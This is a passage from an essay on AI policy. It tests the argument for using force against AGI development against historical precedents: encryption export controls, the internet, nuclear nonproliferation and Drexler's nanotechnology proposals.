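As the voluntary scheme faltered, officials sought stronger controls. FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that he would consider mandatory controls if voluntary escrow failed, and import controls if strong foreign encryption flooded the country (Freeh, 1996, *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96*). A year later he wanted a law requiring manufacturers to build in a way to decrypt messages, according to McCullagh (1997), in *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow; Denning on export ctrls*. Congress never passed such a law.

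### A free program and a lawsuit

By then strong encryption had already spread abroad. In June 1991 somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program by the software developer Phil Zimmermann, on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. PGP used 128-bit keys, and people around the world were soon copying it.

Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Zimmermann said that other people had put the program online. A conviction would have meant 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Critics of the investigation pointed out that anyone could legally send the same code abroad on paper. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, and IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that they warned people not to infer a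 change of policy. In 1997 volunteers in Europe showed how little the distinction between paper and electronic export meant by scanning thousands of printed pages to rebuild a newer version of the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995 over rules that made him register an encryption algorithm as if it were a weapon. The trial judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. She then ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

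Bernstein's case, which people often credit with freeing encryption, put pressure on the government, but the appeals ruling that made it famous has no legal force. A different appeals court did hold in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

### How the government gave way

A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The committee advised against any law barring encryption within the United States, partly because people could get around such a law in so many ways. Officials had often hinted that the public would agree with them if it could see the classified evidence. But 13 of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without that evidence.

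The committee recommended relaxing export controls step by step, to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies, and paying for new technical skills for the police while encryption was still spreading. This is close to Toner's advice about AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes three stages in the government's retreat. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the more lenient Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to add a way of recovering keys within two years. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition. In January 2000 new rules let companies sell encryption of any strength to private buyers in all but seven countries after a single review, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*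 (2000). The rules also let anyone post public encryption source code online if they told the government where it was.

### What officials predicted and what happened

In March 1995, according to a slide from MIT CSAIL, FBI Director Louis Freeh warned Congress that criminals' phone calls would "become indecipherable by law enforcement" unless somebody dealt with encryption soon. Freeh (1997), in *Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*, went further, saying that encryption without key recovery would ultimately "devastate our ability to fight crime". His evidence was still slight, since encryption had frustrated only 12 of the FBI's intercepts in 1996, up from 5 in 1995.

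The U.S. courts publish figures on how often police encounter encryption on wiretaps. The 2010 figures come from Blaze, the 2015 figures from The Washington Times (2016), the 2020 figures from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, and the figures in the last two rows from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|
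| 2010 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

For about twenty years Freeh's prediction looked foolish. When Blaze wrote in 2011, encryption had not kept the police from getting evidence in any of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps. Then messaging apps began to encrypt everything by default. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps that year. Encryption defeated 28 per cent of them, or 35 per cent excluding the 329 on which prosecutors had filed no report.

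Even these figures may be too low. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes FBI official Amy Hess, who objected that agents who expect encryption don't bother to seek a wiretap. The Intercept was sceptical, but the number of wiretaps has since fallen by 58 per cent. Some of the recent fall has other causes, such as staff cuts and government shutdowns, so nobody can say how much is due to encryption.

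Freeh was therefore right that encryption would make many intercepts unreadable, though he expected it much too soon. He was wrong about the consequences. The US violent crime rate in 2024 was about half what it was in 1995. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so this does not show that encryption did no harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the devastation he predicted. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, even though there were a quarter fewer wiretaps.

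Blaze's explanation is that the police adapted. Nearly every encrypted message exists somewhere in readable form, usually on a phone or computer that investigators can seize or hack. Encryption makes it hard to listen to everybody at once, but it hinders the investigation of a single suspect much less.

### The costs on both sides

The export limits kept causing damage long after 2000. In the 1990s, programmers had built deliberately weak "export" ciphers into web browsers and servers to make them work with foreign customers, and many never removed them. In 2015, researchers published two attacks that exploited the remaining ciphers.

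In the first, FREAK, an attacker sitting between a browser and a website tricked them into using a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys need to be much longer than those in the table above, because there are quicker ways to break them than trying every possibility. The researchers could break a 512-bit key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a quarter of secure websites still accepted such keys, including the public website of the National Security Agency, which had helped run the export controls.

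Logjam exploited the same 512-bit limit in another method of agreeing on a key. After a week of preparatory computation, the researchers could break into a connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Nobody has publicly linked a large theft to either attack, so the known harm is mostly the risk and the work of repair. But ordinary web users were still exposed to that risk fifteen years after officials had abandoned the policy, which was aimed at foreign governments and criminals.

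Freely available encryption has also done harm. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker can decrypt them, and the attacker then charges the victim to do so. Victims paid more than $1 billion in 2023, by one industry estimate. In 2024 an attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals caused long delays, and one of the hospitals later found that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death.

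However, restrictions would have done little to prevent this. The necessary mathematics had been in print since the 1970s, and extortionists would have ignored rules requiring them to get export licences or deposit their keys with the government. Ransomware is a harm that comes from encryption existing at all, so it does not belong in a comparison between restricting encryption and leaving it alone.

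Child abuse material is different because the choices of a few large companies matter. A company can search its users' messages for known images only if it can read them, which encryption prevents. Reports to the American clearing house for such material fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default. Part of the drop came from a change in how companies group related reports, but there is no reason to think the abuse itself fell nearly as much. Freeh admitted in 1997 that key recovery would not stop every criminal, but it would still have caught the many offenders who are careless.

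Governments have not given up on limiting strong encryption. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) reports that American officials still complain of "warrant-proof" encryption. But in December 2024, other American officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging because Chinese hackers had broken into the country's phone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of Clipper had described this danger thirty years earlier.

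In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. After American protests Britain reportedly dropped the demand, then issued a narrower one that covered only its own residents. In November 2025 the governments of the European Union abandoned a plan to make companies scan private messages for child abuse material, and backed voluntary scanning instead. Their negotiations with the European Parliament continued into 2026.

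### The internet

People could have made a similar case against the internet. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway, in case the owner had faked the answer. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The Morris worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network.

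A single student, Morris, had accidentally disabled a tenth of the internet, and the number of people able to do the same was bound to grow. The government prosecuted Morris, who received probation and a fine, and paid for a team of specialists at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks, but it did not close the network.

Later worms did far more damage. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, but finished in ten days.

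The internet also spreads dangerous knowledge. After a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill against bomb-making instructions. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information online, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A Justice Department study found in 1997 that the same information was in ordinary reference books. The law Congress passed in 1999 applies only to people who know or intend that their instructions will help someone commit a crime.

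Feinstein's fear was reasonable. The brothers who killed three people by bombing the Boston Marathon in 2013 had read bomb-making instructions in an online al-Qaeda magazine. But her first draft would also have covered chemistry teachers and mining engineers, and an American law would not have stopped the magazine, which came from Yemen.

Stopping the network in 1988 would have seemed a small loss, since it mainly carried messages and files between universities and laboratories. About six billion people now use it to work, learn, bank and talk to their families. These are the forgone benefits, *B*, in the rule for weighing force, and nobody in 1988 could have estimated them even roughly. This is a reason to suspect that people who want to stop a young technology will set *B* too low. The bias may be weaker for AGI, because its makers have been promising enormous benefits for years.

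### Which premises held

The spread premise proved almost completely true for encryption. The ruin premise was false, and an official could have known that in 1995. One of Freeh's most alarming examples was a terrorist in Manila whose laptop held encrypted files about a plan to blow up 11 airliners. The plan could have killed thousands of people, but encryption would only have made it harder to discover. Anyone trying to devastate civilization would still need a weapon capable of it, and encryption does not provide one.

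An argument proves too much if it claims only that a capability will spread and that some people will misuse it terribly. Both claims were true of encryption, so the same argument would have justified raiding everyone who had a copy of PGP. Arguments like Yudkowsky's avoid this problem because they also depend on the ruin premise.

It has more force against people who rely on tiny probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of one day killing everyone with an engineered germ, and that reading everybody's messages would cut that chance by a tenth. In a world of 8 billion people, this would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. That would not justify a war expected to kill 10 million people, but it could justify a great deal of surveillance. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable has reason to be wary of applying the same calculation to AGI.

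The history also bears on the last-resort premise. Milder measures mostly failed, since strong encryption spread abroad despite the export limits and hardly anyone wanted Clipper. An official could have concluded in 1999 that only force remained. Instead, the government gave up trying to control encryption, and the police found other ways to investigate. The failure of mild measures is a reason to use force only if living with the technology would be worse than using force, and living with encryption plainly wasn't worse.

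### Whether released models can be recalled

Once people had copied PGP, no prosecution could undo its release. The same is true of an open-weight AI model, because its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are also a file that people can copy.

Before publication, model weights are easier to control than encryption software was. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook, so guarding any particular copy achieved little. Model weights have to come from a training run, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they stay on one company's servers until somebody publishes or steals them. Guarding them can therefore delay others from getting the same capabilities, though only until rivals catch up.

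PGP ran on any home computer, but the largest models need expensive chips, and a thief with few chips can run few copies. A government that controls chips therefore keeps some control over how a leaked model is used. It loses that control as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models, so the lesson of PGP applies better to a model three years after its release than on the day it comes out.

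Model weights may also have weaker legal protection than source code. Judges who sided with Bernstein reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. People don't read a model's billions of weights for ideas, so a court could more easily treat the model as a machine than as speech.

American policy on AI model weights has repeated part of the history of encryption. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted weights that anyone could download, much as the regulations of 2000 had freed public encryption source code. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

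## Civilian nuclear power

Encryption spread because people could copy it at almost no cost, but a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which nobody can copy. Since the 1950s governments have tried to let countries have reactors while keeping them from building bombs. They have used promises, inspections, export controls, sanctions, sabotage and air raids, so this history is a good test of the last-resort premise, which holds that measures short of force will not suffice.

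### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is already done in making reactor fuel. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 844 of the other atoms to make fuel at 4.5 per cent, and only about 148 more to reach 90 per cent.

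Engineers measure this work by assigning each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the share of uranium-235 in it:

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

The work done is the total value of the uranium that leaves the plant minus the value of the uranium that went in. The results below are for a plant that discards uranium at 0.3 per cent and whose later stages return their leftovers to the start at the natural level.

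| Enrichment reached | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 4.5 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

A country that makes its own reactor fuel can therefore do most of the work towards a bomb without breaking any promise.

The other route is plutonium, which forms in any reactor that burns uranium. A large power reactor makes about 200 kg a year, and inspectors assume that 8 kg is enough for a bomb. But the plutonium is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and a country can't use it without a reprocessing plant to separate it chemically.

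### Atoms for Peace

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, was never adopted. In December 1953, after the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the UN General Assembly. Governments would give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would use the material to supply electricity to countries that lacked it. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied dozens of countries with research reactors.

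The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It helped its members use nuclear technology and checked that they did not misuse it, but it never became the large store of fuel that Eisenhower had described.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this exchange of access for inspection into law. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had already tested bombs promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors check their measurements of the material against the operator's records, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the theft of enough material for one bomb before anyone could build it, so they check separated plutonium about once a month but ordinary reactor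 fuel about once a year.

The treaty has two weaknesses. Peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, and a member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada had given it a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own reprocessing plant, and in May 1974 it exploded a device containing that plutonium. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for sales.

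### Whether reactors lead to bombs

The evidence on whether civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons appears mixed. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

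*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) considers only reactors that generate electricity. It uses data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 to compare how often countries with and without these reactors began to pursue a bomb. The counts in the third column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
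|---|---|---|---|
| None working | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25 per cent |
| At least one working | 592 | 1 | 0.17 per cent |
| None working or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 per cent |
| At least one working or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51 per cent |

Reactors look slightly safe by one definition and rather dangerous by the other because the comparison rests on only 15 weapons programmes. If one more of those programmes had begun in a country with a working reactor, reactors would have looked dangerous by both definitions.

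Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for such differences. In seven, reactors were associated with a lower chance of pursuing a bomb, but none of the nine effects was clearly different from zero. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, a reactor programme raised the odds by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity raised them sevenfold. Miller acknowledges that real effects are hard to detect when countries so rarely pursue a bomb. His results give reason to doubt that reactors have a large effect, but they can't rule out a small one.

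The individual cases are more persuasive. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear power programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons, among them Japan, Sweden, and East and West Germany. Argentina is the only country that had a working power reactor before it began a weapons programme, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria all sought nuclear weapons without a power programme.

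Miller gives two reasons why a nuclear power programme can make it harder to build weapons. The programme attracts spies and inspectors, who may notice a weapons programme beside it. It also makes a country easier to punish, because the country may depend on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. A government that wants to avoid attention does better to build centrifuges in secret, which doesn't require a reactor.

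The two findings are compatible. Fuhrmann counts help with research and training as well as power, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Governments that already want a bomb may also seek peaceful help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. Miller cites work by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig that links the spread of weapons to help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design, as one would expect if most of the danger lies in making fissile material.

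### The nuclear states that never appeared

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, recalls that the French and Chinese tests broke the assumption that only a select few countries could build the bomb. Today there are nine nuclear states. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) describes efforts to stop the spread as mostly successful over several decades, but warns that more states may now want the bomb.

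Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a firm prediction, and governments acted on it. Miller suggests that the fear that reactors would spread the bomb was likewise partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to put the restraints in place. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, since West Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection. But force clearly wasn't the main reason countries held back. Sweden and Switzerland both seriously considered building nuclear weapons and gave up the idea without being attacked.

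In 1963 a reasonable person could have accepted the last-resort premise for nuclear weapons. Kennedy's advisers considered attacking China's nuclear plants. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964, but other countries did not rush to build their own. Milder measures were enough to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low.

Nonproliferation measures did not stop the number of nuclear-armed states from growing. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first bombs after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. A policy can fail three times in half a century and still be a good one if each failure adds one more government that other governments can deter. If Yudkowsky is right about AGI, the first failure would kill everyone, so a policy with the same record would be useless. The nuclear case is therefore strong evidence against the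 last-resort premise for dangers that people can survive, but much weaker evidence against it for AGI as he describes it.

### Where states used force

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that governments are more likely to attack when they expect the other state to use the bomb or become aggressive in other ways. Fear of international condemnation seems to matter less.

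In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a strike that Yudkowsky cites as a precedent. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. It prevented Iraq from making plutonium there, but Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, with a far larger staff. In 1983 the CIA could not identify an Iraqi weapons programme. Miller writes that Iraq was still probably only a few years from a crude bomb when inspectors dismantled its programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it, so Osirak is a poor precedent for an argument that depends on force being effective.

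Syria is a better example. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in the desert with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, did not retaliate and never rebuilt it. As far as anyone knows, the raid ended the programme. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because Syria had a single site, depended on foreign experts and had no nuclear industry of its own.

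Sabotage was less decisive. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. The malware also spread to tens of thousands of other computers around the world, so anyone could study how it worked.

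On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. American officials soon gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. An early intelligence report put the delay at a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, Associated Press, 2025). The Pentagon then said one to two years (Al-Monitor, 2025). The Director of National Intelligence said that rebuilding the three main sites would take "years" (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*).

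Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* distinguishes the time Iran would need to rebuild its whole programme from the time it would need to make one bomb. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* reports that American agencies estimated the time to make one bomb at about three to six months before the attack and nine months to a year afterwards. The attack therefore added roughly half a year.

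A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026. After two months the estimate had not changed, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026). The attackers had mostly targeted Iran's conventional forces, government and industry, so the unchanged estimate is weak evidence about what further raids on nuclear sites could have achieved. The war also set off a global energy crisis, because Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

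The most worrying side effect of the bombing is that nobody outside Iran knows where its highly enriched uranium is. The IAEA last estimated the stock at 440.9 kg, as of the day the bombing began (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Iran had enriched this uranium to 60 per cent, which is about 98 per cent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and the stock would be enough for roughly ten bombs. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told them what happened to the uranium.

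Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* warned in July 2025 that the attack might push Iran towards building a bomb in the long run. In November 2026, Iranian MPs were debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

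In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict inspections and a 3.67 per cent limit on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months. The delay was at least as long as the one from the raids, and inspectors could see what Iran was doing. But many of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the 3.67 per cent limit.

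Attacks can also weaken the inspections that make force less necessary. Many of the nuclear programmes Fuhrmann examines in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection when another state attacked them. A government that sees this may doubt that letting inspectors in will protect it from attack. A treaty on AI that relied on airstrikes would have the same problem unless its members were confident that nobody would attack a state that complied.

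### The price of fewer reactors

Restricting reactors themselves has done considerable harm. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal would have generated nearly all of the reactors' electricity and gas the rest, and multiplied each share by the deaths that fuel causes per terawatt-hour, about 29 for coal and 3 for gas. They attributed about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power over the same period. The death rates for coal and gas could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. If gas had replaced all the reactors, nuclear power would have prevented only about a tenth as many deaths.

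Germany provides more direct evidence because it closed working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how the country's other power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. Even the largest estimates of the savings from fewer accidents and less waste were far smaller.

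Aaronson was thinking of losses like these when he compared fear of AI with the campaign against nuclear power. But the people who closed the reactors mainly feared accidents and waste, whereas the proliferation argument would have aimed to prevent nuclear war.

To apply the rule for weighing force to that aim, suppose that a ban had stopped all nuclear power in 1971, and that a nuclear war would kill one billion people. To make up for 1.84 million extra deaths from pollution, the ban would have had to lower the chance of war by about 0.18 percentage points. If enforcing it were expected to cause another 10 million deaths, it would have had to lower the chance by about 1.2 points. Those thresholds are not impossibly high, so the benefits of reactors alone don't show that a ban would have been absurd. The better objection is that a ban would hardly have lowered the risk. The superpowers already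 had their bombs, most nuclear states had relied mainly on military programmes rather than power stations for theirs, and inspections and export controls dealt with part of the remaining danger with far less harm.

### Whether caution spreads

Some people who oppose restrictions on AI worry less about AI than about other technologies. They think the public has a single attitude to technical progress, so caution about one invention turns into caution about all of them. The history of nuclear power doesn't fit this view very well. In 1973 American officials expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. Over the same period, computers, mobile phones and genetic engineering advanced rapidly.

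Caution did spread within the nuclear field. Engineers gave up plans to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and most new reactors still use designs that are decades old. General laws can also slow many industries at once. American rules on environmental review, for example, have slowed railways and power lines as well as reactors. Nobody can count the inventions a less cautious society would have produced, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Still, it suggests that a narrow restriction on AI need not hold back medicine or energy, except where those fields would have relied on the AI.

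### Restricting one step

Governments concentrated on restricting the step that produces bomb material and never stopped the spread of nuclear technology as a whole. In the 1970s suppliers planned to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller reports that in every case American pressure at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or adding safeguards.

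Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes the strictest version of this policy, known as the "Gold Standard". The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel in exchange for American cooperation, and Taiwan later did the same. The Emirates now get about a quarter of their electricity from four reactors and buy the fuel abroad, so they have lost very little.

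The arrangement is unequal, since Japan makes its own fuel and the nuclear powers keep their bombs. It also has to forbid more than bomb-making, because enriching uranium to the level of ordinary fuel is already three quarters of the work of enriching it to weapons grade. A country allowed to enrich uranium to 5 per cent would be close to a bomb whenever it chose to break the rule. A ban on enrichment works because buying fuel is a good substitute for making it.

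### Whether AI has such a step

The closest equivalent to bomb material is the advanced chip, since developers need thousands of them to train the most capable models.

| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A dozen or so states | Mostly one Taiwanese company, using machines from one Dutch company |
| Amount needed for a given danger | Nearly constant | Falls to about a third each year |
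| Ordinary uses | Few | Very many |
| What inspectors can detect | Radioactive traces | The power and heat of a large cluster |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | A few years |

Chips are easier to control in that their manufacture is even more concentrated, and a country that lost its supply would fall behind as its old chips became obsolete. But the second row matters most. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, as Toner described, whereas a bomb needs nearly as much plutonium now as it did in 1945.

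In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Governments did not have to rebuild nuclear controls every few years, but one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat controls based on chips. Kapoor and Narayanan would still accept export controls on chips as a modest measure. Their objection, like Toner's, is weaker against a temporary ban than a permanent one, since even a few years could be enough to improve safety research or negotiate something better.

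The dangerous step is also harder to separate from the useful one in AI. Enrichment to 90 per cent has hardly any civilian purpose, whereas the largest training runs produce the models that customers most want. Part of the nuclear bargain might still work for AI, because most people who use AI don't need to train it, just as countries that buy reactor fuel don't need to enrich uranium. A treaty could let everyone use approved models while limiting who may train more powerful ones. Like the nuclear treaty, it would leave a few states or companies in charge of a technology that everyone else depended on. It would fail if somebody published the weights of a dangerous model.

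The measures in place in late 2026 are much weaker than this. The American government restricts exports of advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra safety duties on companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training above a tenth of that level.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is closer to a voluntary corporate audit than to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nuclear inspectors work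 for an international agency and report to its member states, while the accord's auditors will work for the companies they examine.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and it would bind only people under American jurisdiction. A critic in Reason argued that it would make some of today's AI illegal. Banning systems by their traits carries this risk because useful systems may share those traits.

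In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That looks more like a ban on enrichment, because it would prohibit one activity and let people keep using the models they have. But AI already writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. A law would have to specify how much of that work AI may do, and inspectors would have to be able to check whether a company had exceeded the limit.

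## Molecular nanotechnology and the plan for active shields

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that no treaty could draw a line between safe and dangerous AI research. He thought the same about molecular nanotechnology, a way of building things molecule by molecule that he believed could destroy all life on Earth. His argument is very like the proliferation argument, but it is mostly about a technology that still does not exist.

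### Assemblers and grey goo

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler imagined tiny machines, called assemblers, that would instead hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points. With the right instructions and raw materials, an assembler could build almost anything, including a copy of itself.

In Drexler's example, an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy does the same. After *n* rounds there are 2^*n* machines. Ten hours is 36 rounds, which gives about 69 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Real assemblers would run out of raw material long before that. But somebody might build assemblers that fed on living things, and these would have enough material to keep copying themselves until they had eaten most of the living things on Earth. Drexler warned that such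 machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known as grey goo.

### Getting there first

Drexler considered the ways to stop the research and rejected each one. A scientist who refuses to take part leaves the work to somebody else. If the democracies ban the research at home, a more repressive state takes the lead and may conquer or exterminate them. He found a worldwide ban more promising, but thought governments would not agree on where to stop. Modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military and economic benefits. He also did not expect inspectors to be able to find a microscopic replicator or AI software.

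He also rejected using force to stop the research. Because nobody could verify that a country had stopped, one power would have to conquer and occupy its rivals, some of which had nuclear weapons. The conqueror would then have to give up the research itself and monitor the whole world forever. If its surveillance failed, a threat would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been allowed to work openly on defences against it.

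His own plan was for the democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to build active shields, automated systems that protect people without threatening anyone. His simplest example is a system in space that destroys any mass launch of missiles, whichever side fires them, and can't attack anything else. A shield against hostile replicators would consist of nanomachines that worked like an immune system. Until this shield was ready, the democracies would study assemblers in sealed laboratories and keep the details secret. They would also offer the Soviet Union a part in the project and avoid threatening any government's control of its territory.

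Most of this fits the five premises.

| Premise | Drexler's position in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Spread | In the long run, even a hacker in a basement might make the breakthrough |
| Ruin | Replicators could consume the biosphere |
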